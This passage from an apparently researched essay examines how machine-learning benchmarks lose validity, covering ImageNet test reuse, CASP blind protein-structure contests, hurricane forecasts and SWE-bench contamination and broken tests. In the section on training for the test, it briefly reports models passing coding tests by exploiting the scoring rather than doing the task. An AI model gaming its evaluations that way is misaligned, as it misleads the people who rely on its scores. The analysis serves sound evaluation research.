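Researchers came to treat ImageNet scores as a measure of progress in computer vision as a whole, and this drew criticism. No fixed set of pictures can represent vision in general, and ImageNet's set was unusual. Of the 1,000 categories, 118 were dog breeds and only three were kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A system could get better at telling spaniels apart without improving at much else that people use vision for. In the M(F) ∧ A → I scheme, inferring general progress in vision from ImageNet scores required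 assumptions that few people had stated.

Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better at many other image tasks, and engineers used them. Defenders of the method usually cite this record. It supports the claim that the networks became better at recognising things in photographs, for which researchers went on to collect evidence, but it doesn't support a claim about general visual ability, which nobody has defined.

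Another objection is that shared tests narrow a field over time. Bernard Koch and David Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) calls the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursues one kind of method. Several researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed had the same worry. One said that everybody "collapses on this one approach" and abandons the rest. Another knew linguists who had left the field because its focus on machine learning alienated them. The interviewees also blamed benchmarks for the neglect of ideas that did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which languished until about 2011.

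Other interviewees disagreed sharply, saying that comparing results on a common test had brought people together and helped the field drop methods that researchers admired for their elegance but that did not work very well. The dispute is hard to settle from the record, because the success of deep learning shows that one approach worked but not what would have happened if money had been spread more evenly in the 2010s. Neural networks also provide evidence for both sides. Benchmark culture probably kept them short of funding for years, but then benchmark results showed their value in a single afternoon to people who had not wanted to hear about it.

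### What a held-out score guarantees

Some simple statistics show why AlexNet's lead could not have been luck. The error of a model f on held-out images is called its empirical error, written R̂(f). It estimates the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where ℓ again counts each mistake as 1. This is the error rate over an unlimited supply of images X, with correct labels Y, from the same source. Nobody can observe it directly, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the two numbers are likely to differ. If someone fixes the model before looking at the n test images, then for any margin ε

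P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To find the margin for 95% confidence, set the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

Researchers usually report ImageNet results on a set of 50,000 images. For a set of that size, the margin of error is about 0.61 percentage points, however complicated the model is.

Now suppose that 1,000 teams each fix a model in advance and test it on the same images. The chance that at least one of the scores is off by more than ε is no greater than the 1,000 separate chances added together. The 2 in the formula therefore becomes 2,000, and the margin becomes

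ε = √(ln(2000/0.05) / 2n)

which is about 1.0 percentage points. A thousand times as many models widen the margin by only 70%, because the number of models enters through its logarithm. If every score is within a point of the truth, a gap of 11 points between two entries must reflect a real difference of at least nine.

This guarantee assumes that nobody chose a model after seeing how earlier ones had scored. In practice, researchers routinely try a change, look at the test score, keep the change if the score went up, and try another. The later models then depend on the test images, so the guarantee no longer holds.

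Hardt and Recht give an extreme example of how bad this can get. Suppose 10,000 "models" answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. About half will score slightly above 50% by luck. If only those models vote on each question, the majority will be right on about 71% of the test questions, although it will still do no better than a coin toss on new ones. With 1,000 models and 50,000 questions, the vote would score about 53%, an error of three points, compared with one point for models chosen in advance. In general, with k models and n questions, this error grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the margin for models chosen in advance grows only as √(log k / n).

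Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against "training on the testing data" in their 1973 textbook. Later textbooks advised researchers not to use the test set until the very end. But machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and tested models on the popular ones tens of thousands of times.

A competition can use a second hidden test set to keep teams from fitting their entries to the final test. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. It kept about three million ratings secret, using half for a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so teams could adapt to the leaderboard without learning anything about the second half. With ImageNet, researchers usually kept testing on the same published images year after year.

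### A second ImageNet

By the late 2010s nobody knew how much of the improvement on ImageNet was real and how much came from years of adapting models to the same images. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar found out by making a new test set, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched for candidate pictures and had paid workers check them, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They then tested many published models on the new pictures, which could not have influenced any of the models. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

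Every model did worse, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which *Datasets* equates to about five years of progress in the field. The drop at first looked like the disaster that textbooks had warned of.

Another possible explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite the care taken to match them to the old ones. If adaptation to the old test had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had had the most years of feedback from that test. In fact, the newer and more accurate models lost less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to subtle differences between the two sets of pictures.

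Models that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one, and the old and new accuracies lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. A researcher who had spent years pursuing small gains on the old pictures would have been following a good strategy for the new pictures too.

The textbook fear was largely unfounded, at least for these benchmarks. Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons, though they don't claim these explain everything. Successful models resemble one another and tend to get the same pictures right, so 1,000 of them explore the test set less thoroughly than 1,000 random guessers would. Researchers also tend to publish only when they clearly beat the previous best and to ignore smaller changes in the score, so less information leaks from the test into the next model. Avrim Blum and Hardt had earlier turned this second habit into a rule for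 leaderboards, called the Ladder. A leaderboard using the Ladder shows a new score only if that score beats the record by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the record. They proved that such a leaderboard stays accurate for the best model even when competitors adapt to it.

The fall is about twenty times as large as the 0.6-point margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin covers only chance differences between sets of pictures drawn from the same source, and Recht and colleagues had changed the source slightly while trying hard not to. *Datasets* concludes that a claim to have reached 95% accuracy in image classification cannot be true or false as it stands, because the figure depends so heavily on which pictures are used. A critic who gets 83% on other pictures has not contradicted such a claim, but others can check it if it names the test set.

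### Rankings without levels

Hardt has since developed these findings into a general account of benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and summarises it in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The article calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke the statistical rules and the field advanced anyway. Hardt attributes this progress to benchmarks' ability to rank models, even though they measure performance poorly. Accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models usually does.

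The evidence for this goes well beyond the 2019 experiment. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has ten categories of tiny pictures and ImageNet has 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs. The most demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but consists of noisy web material chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

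When experts relabelled ImageNet pictures so that each could have several correct answers, the gaps between the leading models shrank. Slightly distorting a picture can still sharply reduce accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka nonetheless find the inference from rankings much better supported than the inference from scores, and think it is enough for tracking engineering progress.

An engineer choosing a model for a new set of pictures mostly needs a ranking. A stable ranking can also show that this year's model is better than last year's, and a series of them can show improvement continuing for a decade. But a claim that a model is "close to human level" depends on the size of the gap between its score and people's. On ImageNet, differences between the old and new pictures that the experimenters had tried to avoid were enough to shift every model's score by five years' worth of progress. A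 model that scores two points below people on one test set could well score ten points below them on the next, or ahead of them.

Even rankings are less reliable for language models, because the models usually lack the first element of the Common Task Framework, a shared training set. Competitors on ImageNet trained on the same published pictures, so the better score generally belonged to the better method. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, mostly from the internet, and outsiders usually don't know what those collections contain. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed. A weaker model can rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test, even if it never contained the test questions. Rankings are less reliable still when the training data includes the actual questions, a problem that later affected coding benchmarks.

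Language models also do many different tasks, so benchmark makers combine scores on dozens of tasks into one ranking. In voting theory, every way of combining many voters' preferences has some undesirable property, and the same problem arises here, with tasks in place of voters. The more varied the tasks are, the more the ranking depends on things that shouldn't matter. For example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

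A third weakness appears when models become as good as the people who would mark their answers. Benchmark makers can use another model as the judge, but such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a sample of human judgements, but that is expensive. Hardt reports that when the model being marked is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

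Hardt's remedy for the cramming problem is to give every model the same additional training on material for the task before the test, so that differences in earlier preparation matter less. This restores something like the common training set of the ImageNet years without retraining the models from scratch. But the examiner has to be able to train every model in the comparison, and the companies that own the strongest ones do not always allow it.

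## Protein structure prediction: testing on answers nobody has yet seen

Examiners who cannot control what a system trained on can instead test it on questions whose answers nobody has published. Biologists have done this since 1994 in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Reading the sequence of amino acids is fairly easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years, so researchers have tried since the 1960s to compute the shape from the sequence.

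### How the contest works

The contest is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, and it takes place every two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the procedure as its organisers:

1. Laboratories that have just measured a protein's shape, or are about to, tell the organisers and keep the result confidential.
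2. The organisers publish the protein's amino acid sequence.
3. Entrants submit predicted shapes, usually within three weeks. Automatic prediction servers have 72 hours.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes, without knowing who submitted which.
5. The organisers publish the predictions and the scores.

Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026). The contest resembles the Common Task Framework, except that every round has new test questions. Entrants also have much the same examples to learn from, because most known protein structures are in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

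The main score is called GDT_TS. The scorer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid is from its measured position. Distances are in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about one and a half ångströms apart. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on, then the score, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives it, is

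GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a program predicts the shape of a protein with 200 amino acids. It places 120 of them within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 160 within 2, 184 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The score is the average of those percentages (60, 80, 92 and 100), which is 83. A random shape scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the atomic details are right too. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the measurements contain errors. The organisers treat anything above 90 as competitive with a laboratory measurement.

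### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

Entrants had always done best when a laboratory had already measured the structure of a related protein, which they could use as a template. Without a template, their scores were much lower and hardly improved for years.

One way to predict a protein's structure without a template is to work out which amino acids touch each other. If two of them touch, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other across related proteins, so comparing those proteins' sequences gives clues to the shape. Between 2000 and 2014, only about 20% of the contacts that the best methods predicted most confidently were real. Better statistical methods raised that share to 47% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018.

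Google's AI company DeepMind first entered in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. Its network estimated the distances between amino acids as well as the contacts, and its predictions were the most accurate overall. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) reported in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the best 2018 predictions scored above 60 on average even for the hardest proteins. The predicted folds were now mostly right, but many details were still wrong.

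In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a redesigned network that produced the positions of the atoms directly. The trend line for the best predictions ran from a score of about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. AlphaFold 2 made nearly all of these predictions, and other groups beat it on only four targets. Of the 96 proteins and parts of proteins assessed, about two-thirds scored above 90. The two-thirds figure is only approximate because the sample is small by the standards of ImageNet, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 14 percentage points for 96 independent cases. But no such margin could account for a rise of more than 20 points on the hardest proteins in two years.

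Other entrants also improved. The second-best method of 2020 outperformed the best of 2018, according to *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, even though DeepMind had not released the code for its first system.

Before 2020 the assessors could safely blame most mismatches on the prediction, but now they had to examine the measurements too, as Duhem would have advised. For example, X-ray measurement requires a crystal, in which neighbouring molecules can push part of a protein out of its natural shape. One assessor studied 105 amino acids where the best predictions disagreed with the measured structures, and 64 were close to such a neighbour. Some of the evidence against the measured structures was independent of the predictions. For one protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. In another case, experimenters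 used a prediction to find and correct a mistake in their structure.

### What the organisers concluded

Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded from the 2020 round that the problem of computing structures from sequences was solved, "at least for single, ordered proteins". Ordered proteins settle into a stable shape. Many proteins work only in complexes with others, and progress on predicting those complexes was small that year.

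The contests since then have tested how far the success extends. Accuracy on complexes rose enormously in 2022. By 2024 the scores for single proteins had almost stopped rising, which Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, attribute mainly to errors in the measurements. That part of the contest is close to saturated. Other parts are not:

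- RNA, a molecule related to DNA, remains difficult. Without a related structure to copy, almost all predictions were poor, and neural networks did no better than older methods. The organisers suspect that there are too few known RNA structures to train on.
- For antibodies attached to their targets, even an impressive entry scored poorly on three of eight cases.
- Predictions of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins were often less accurate than experiments.
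- Some molecules switch between several shapes, and methods usually predicted the alternatives badly.

The 2026 round concentrated on these areas. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the conference in Rome, including for single proteins and immune complexes. These are rankings, so they don't show whether predictions of immune complexes are now accurate enough to replace experiments.

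### Why this is close to a risky prediction

The laboratories had not released the measured shapes used to score AlphaFold 2, so nobody could have trained it on them unless somebody leaked a result. The organisers also grade each target by its resemblance to known structures, which helps show whether a system has simply copied similar proteins. Among the hardest targets, which had no detectable relative of known shape, 75% of the best predictions still scored 80 or more.

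Holding back the answers also prevents a subtler kind of cheating, reporting only the best of many runs. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a small network 1,000 times on the same data, changing only its random starting values, and used it to extend a curve beyond the data. The error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A researcher who already has the answers can publish only the run with an error of about 29, but a CASP entrant has to choose what to submit before the answers are released.

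AlphaFold 2's predictions were also risky in Popper's sense, and their accuracy surprised specialists. In 2008 the organisers had added a category for refining rough predictions because they assumed that methods based on known structures would need help from physical simulation to reach atomic accuracy. After the 2020 round they wrote that this assumption seemed to be wrong. The contest's results have also contradicted optimistic claims about AI. Some researchers claimed that neural networks had solved RNA structure prediction, but the 2024 results showed that they had not.

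Such a result can refute only a claim about a method's accuracy. If AlphaFold 2 had scored 50, DeepMind would have had to drop the claim that the method could match experiments, but the score would not have refuted any theory of how proteins fold. In this respect the contest is more like Harrison's voyage to Jamaica, which tested a clock, than the 1919 eclipse observations, which tested a theory of gravity.

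### What the score leaves out

Some biologists objected to calling the folding problem solved, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the finished shape without showing how the chain folds into it. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, which play no part in the physical folding process. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that accuracy on the hardest targets no longer depended on how many related sequences were available, although DeepMind, in a larger study, still found some dependence when there were fewer than about 30.

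The objection about the folding process goes back to a 1968 argument that a protein chain has far too many possible shapes to find the right one without following a specific path. The organisers consider this a fallacy, because the chain's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. They note that biochemists have designed many proteins that fold successfully without planning a path for them. But they accept that nobody knows exactly what the network has learned. For example, it correctly predicted the parts of two proteins that hold zinc atoms, although its calculation didn't include the zinc. A simulation of the physical forces would normally need the zinc to get those parts right.

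CASP's sample of proteins is also unrepresentative. It includes only proteins whose structures laboratories chose to measure and were able to measure, which leaves out most proteins without a stable shape. The results are therefore strong evidence of how well a method predicts the structures of proteins like those tested, but weaker evidence for other proteins.

Suitable new targets are becoming harder to find. Laboratories supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, but the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* advises them that a protein is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, can predict it well. Leaving out easy proteins keeps the contest useful but makes average scores harder to compare between rounds.

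Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, John Moult, one of CASP's founders, told Randolph that the company had picked a problem where it could show success or failure "in a clean way". He added that "a whole string" of related problems are still not fully solved.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Forecasting where a hurricane will be in five days is an even purer blind test, because no laboratory has an answer that could leak. Google DeepMind also makes a hurricane model, and meteorologists have scored it against other forecasts for two seasons. In 2025 it was the best of 11 models and beat the official American forecast, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025).

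It did so again in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's errors in predicting storms' positions were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center, with the largest advantage for forecasts five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength only about as well as the center did, and an older method that combines several models did better than both. One season contains few storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm are not independent, so the repeat of the 2025 result matters more than the exact percentage.

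Average error doesn't measure how much a model's forecasts change between runs, which forecasters care about. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest overall error, but its forecasts jumped about, while the center's shifted steadily east. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't change every six hours.

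Live results are also better evidence than tests on past storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The comparison used storms from 2023 and 2024, whose paths were already known when the company ran it. The European weather centre's AI model predicted the strength of storms less accurately than simple historical averages did. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error on the storms of 2025 to a third of its previous size, but only new storms can show whether the correction works on weather the developers hadn't seen.

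As with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's storm model became accurate before anyone had fully explained why. Meteorologists thought predicting a storm's strength required very fine detail, but the model works on a 28-kilometre grid, and DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand why that is enough.

### Why general ability has no such test

A protein's shape and a storm's path don't depend on what anyone thinks of the predictions. Much intellectual work has no correct answer that is settled independently in this way. If an AI system writes a legal argument or a plan for a school, people have to judge how good it is, and experts may disagree. Examiners can write new questions to prevent contamination, but for work like this the marks are only as good as the examiners' judgement.

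Without measurements to check against, judges can fail to recognize the best predictions, as happened in 2020. During the pandemic, CASP's participants predicted the shapes of ten coronavirus proteins that no laboratory had measured. They chose among the predictions using programs that estimate accuracy, but the programs disagreed. Laboratories later measured two of the ten proteins, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the programs that looked for agreement among predictions failed because the best predictions were so unlike the rest. Examiners could make the same mistake if they mark a very capable AI system by comparing its answers with the usual ones.

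Examiners could instead enter one system in dozens of blind contests, on proteins, storms, crop yields and anything else that someone will soon measure. Good results across all of them would be evidence of breadth, which neither AlphaFold 2 nor the hurricane model can provide because each does one job. But someone would still have to choose the contests and decide how much each counts. The contests would also leave out work such as teaching or management, where results can take years to appear and depend on many other things.

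## SWE-bench: how a coding test stops measuring

Programming is intellectual work that a machine can partly grade. Programmers write small programs to test whether their code works, and these tests give the same result no matter who wrote the code. SWE-bench (short for "software engineering benchmark") uses such tests to score AI models on real software repairs. It became the standard measure of progress in AI coding, but OpenAI, one of the leading AI developers, lost confidence in two successive versions of it.

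### How the tests mark a repair

*SWE-bench* (2023), by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem began as an "issue", a public report of a bug or missing feature, which somebody later resolved by changing the code.

One issue came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its login function searched the database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The programmer who fixed this added two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. In SWE-bench, a model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to edit the code itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of hidden tests that then mark the result:

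- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed;
- tests that passed before the repair and should still pass, which catch repairs that break something else.

A repair counts only if it passes every test, and the score is the share of problems solved. A model needs extra software, called a harness, to open files, run commands and submit its repair. The model and harness together make up an agent.

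### Two climbs to about 80%

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some of the unsolved problems were close to impossible because the issue was vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored about 84%. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro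 instead.

Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, and panels of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the true share could be higher.

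The best model already scored about 80%, although a model that passed only sound tasks would score no higher than about 70% if 30% of the tasks are broken. It solved about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 broken tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that barely check the requested feature, which makes the tasks too easy to pass. That leaves at least 36 passes (26 using the researchers' lower count of broken tasks) on tasks with some other fault, such as a test for something the instructions never mentioned. A model could pass such a task by a lucky guess, or because it had seen the answer.

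### Contamination

OpenAI looked for direct signs that models had been trained on the answers to Verified. It used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the approach to draw out memorized details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix when given only a problem's identification code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while working on another Django problem, recalled a setting that Django had added in a later version. The hidden tests required that setting, though the issue did not specify it.

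If a model recites an answer, it has seen that answer before, but this doesn't show how much of its score depends on having seen it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured this by disguising the code. They renamed its parts consistently, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered and rewrote sections of the code and reworded the issue. The program still behaved the same way and had the same bug. Their software translated each repair back into the original names so that the original tests could check it.

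| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the issue made little difference to any model tested on that change alone, and renaming reduced performance the most.

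Unfamiliar names could also make the work harder for any programmer, with or without a memory of the original. Chen and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the names themselves did not make the problems harder, but it is weak evidence. On Verified the model had lost about a quarter of its successes, and a similar loss here would be only four or five problems, which chance could hide. The number of steps is stronger evidence. The disguise made the model take 76% more steps on Verified but only 8% more on the new problems, so unfamiliar names added little work when the model had nothing to remember.

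Contamination also differs between models, so it affects rankings as well as scores. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents had to write whole programs that were already publicly available. The researchers measured what share of the 12-symbol sequences in each agent's code also appeared in the original. The share exceeded 50% on 30 tasks for Claude Fable 5 and on 25 for Claude Opus 5, but never for eight other models. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' answers with the originals on other kinds of work, such as reorganising code and writing tests, and found too little overlap for word-for-word recall.

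Some researchers have argued that contamination matters little. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench finding that older issues were no easier for models than newer ones. But that finding dates from 2023, when the best model solved under 2% of the problems, so there were few successes that memorization could have explained. A model can also see the answer without having trained on it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 manual check that found the solution in the issue text or its comments for 32.67% of successful repairs.

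### Faulty tests

Over-strict tests make models look worse than they are. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI audited in Verified, the tests passed only repairs written in a particular way. One issue was a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read a certain kind of label. The tests would run only if the repair contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things that the issue had left out. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three although the problem described only one.

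Lenient tests have the opposite effect. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used stricter tests that another team had written for Verified. For the median agent among the top 30, these tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that had passed the original tests.

Even a correct repair may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of such projects to review repairs that had passed the tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading scores too literally, not as evidence of a basic limit on what the agents can do.

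### Harnesses, repeated attempts and training for the test

A better harness can raise a score without any change in the model. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), another coding benchmark, names each agent after its model but warns that "the harness is part of what we measure". This makes many published comparisons unreliable. Dong and colleagues reviewed the documents that seven developers released with 57 of their leading models. Only about a third of the results for agents used the same benchmark version, tasks and harness as the developer's previous model. CAIS runs every model in the same setup, which makes comparisons between models fairer but may lower the score of a model that works best with its developer's own software.

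Repeated attempts can raise a score too. *When Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes "mean-of-4", the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from "best-of-4", the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt, its mean-of-4 would be 50% and its best-of-4 about 94%. Real tasks are less uniform, but the effect is still large. The top ten agents on Verified each solve no more than about 80% of the problems, but together they solve 91%. Choosing the best attempt is legitimate if the agent does it without the hidden tests, since a customer could pay for the same thing. A score that depends on the hidden tests to choose the attempt measures performance that no customer can get.

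Developers can also train for the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for developers who pursue high scores while their models lag in the abilities the scores should reflect. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the writer Nathan Lambert attributes this incentive to developers understanding how to raise scores much better than how to design tests: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Models also sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

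Outsiders can't easily measure how much companies train for a test, because companies rarely publish what they train on. One indirect sign would be benchmarks becoming less reliable as they age, since developers have had more chances to train for them.

### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for this pattern in 60 text-based benchmarks. By their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and also close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are alike but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. They compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty of that gap, SE:

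R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An S near 1 means the top five models are effectively tied. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. With an uncertainty of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if its S was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which gives MATH-500 about 22 questions instead of 500. With all 500, the uncertainty falls to 0.7 points and S to 0.14, so MATH-500 would no longer count as saturated. When they tried the full n, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five bands, although the order from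 most to least saturated hardly changed. S also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, got 0.99 because it had stagnated, although its best models scored only about 79%.

Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit, but the result is plausible because secrecy only stops models from memorising the answers. Developers can still train on similar questions, and models can still really improve. Benchmarks curated by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though the crowdsourced ones were older on average, which may explain some of the difference.

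A benchmark's age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This rise is consistent with Goodhart's law but small enough to be chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a smaller uncertainty.

### What pass/fail grading throws away

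Dong and colleagues argue that the tasks in a saturated benchmark are often still hard enough and the scoring is at fault, though the usual response is to write a harder benchmark. In November 2026 they published a re-scoring of eight agent benchmarks. One of them, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants earn points. Scored by points, the top ten models fall into three distinguishable groups. When Dong and colleagues marked the same runs pass or fail, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark, all ten models tied. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that score, and pass/fail marking gave them no credit for the margin.

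Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score made it possible to tell the newest models apart again, but 89% of the older ones then got zero on every contest, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

They propose a graded score instead. Let J be the quantity that the task measures, such as the speed of a program, J₀ a baseline and J₁ the result of a good reference solution. A run that fails the basic checks gets 0. Any other run gets

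s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Matching the reference earns 1, and the cap stops one freakish result from dominating the average.

In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent has to make a program run faster. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both passed in all three of their attempts, so they tie under pass/fail marking. But Claude's typical version ran 10.9 times as fast as the original, and GPT-6 Astra's ran 1.3 times as fast. A finer score divides the logarithm of the agent's speedup by the logarithm of the reference solution's speedup, and caps the result at 3. The reference solution also ran 1.3 times as fast as the original, so GPT-6 Astra scores 1. Claude's score would be log 10.9 / log 1.3, or about 9.1, but the cap cuts it to 3. Such a large cut is a sign that the reference is weak. With a reference 8 times as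 fast as the original, Claude would score about 1.15 and GPT-6 Astra about 0.13.

Three attempts are too few to rank the models overall. Dong and colleagues found graded marking useful mainly where pass/fail marking had already stopped separating the best models. It offers little for SWE-bench, because in a sample of 30 problems from Verified they found none whose tests measured a quantity that could be graded. Verified also has too few problems to separate the leading agents. With 500 verdicts, it can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points, and neighbours in the top ten are at most 1.4 points apart.

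### Outgrown or learned?

Developers may abandon a coding benchmark because their models have become better programmers, or because the models have learned that particular test. If the models have become better programmers, they should do as well on disguised versions of the code and on new problems of the same difficulty, and they should improve at tasks that no developer trained them for. They should still fail tests that require a name that the problem description never mentions.

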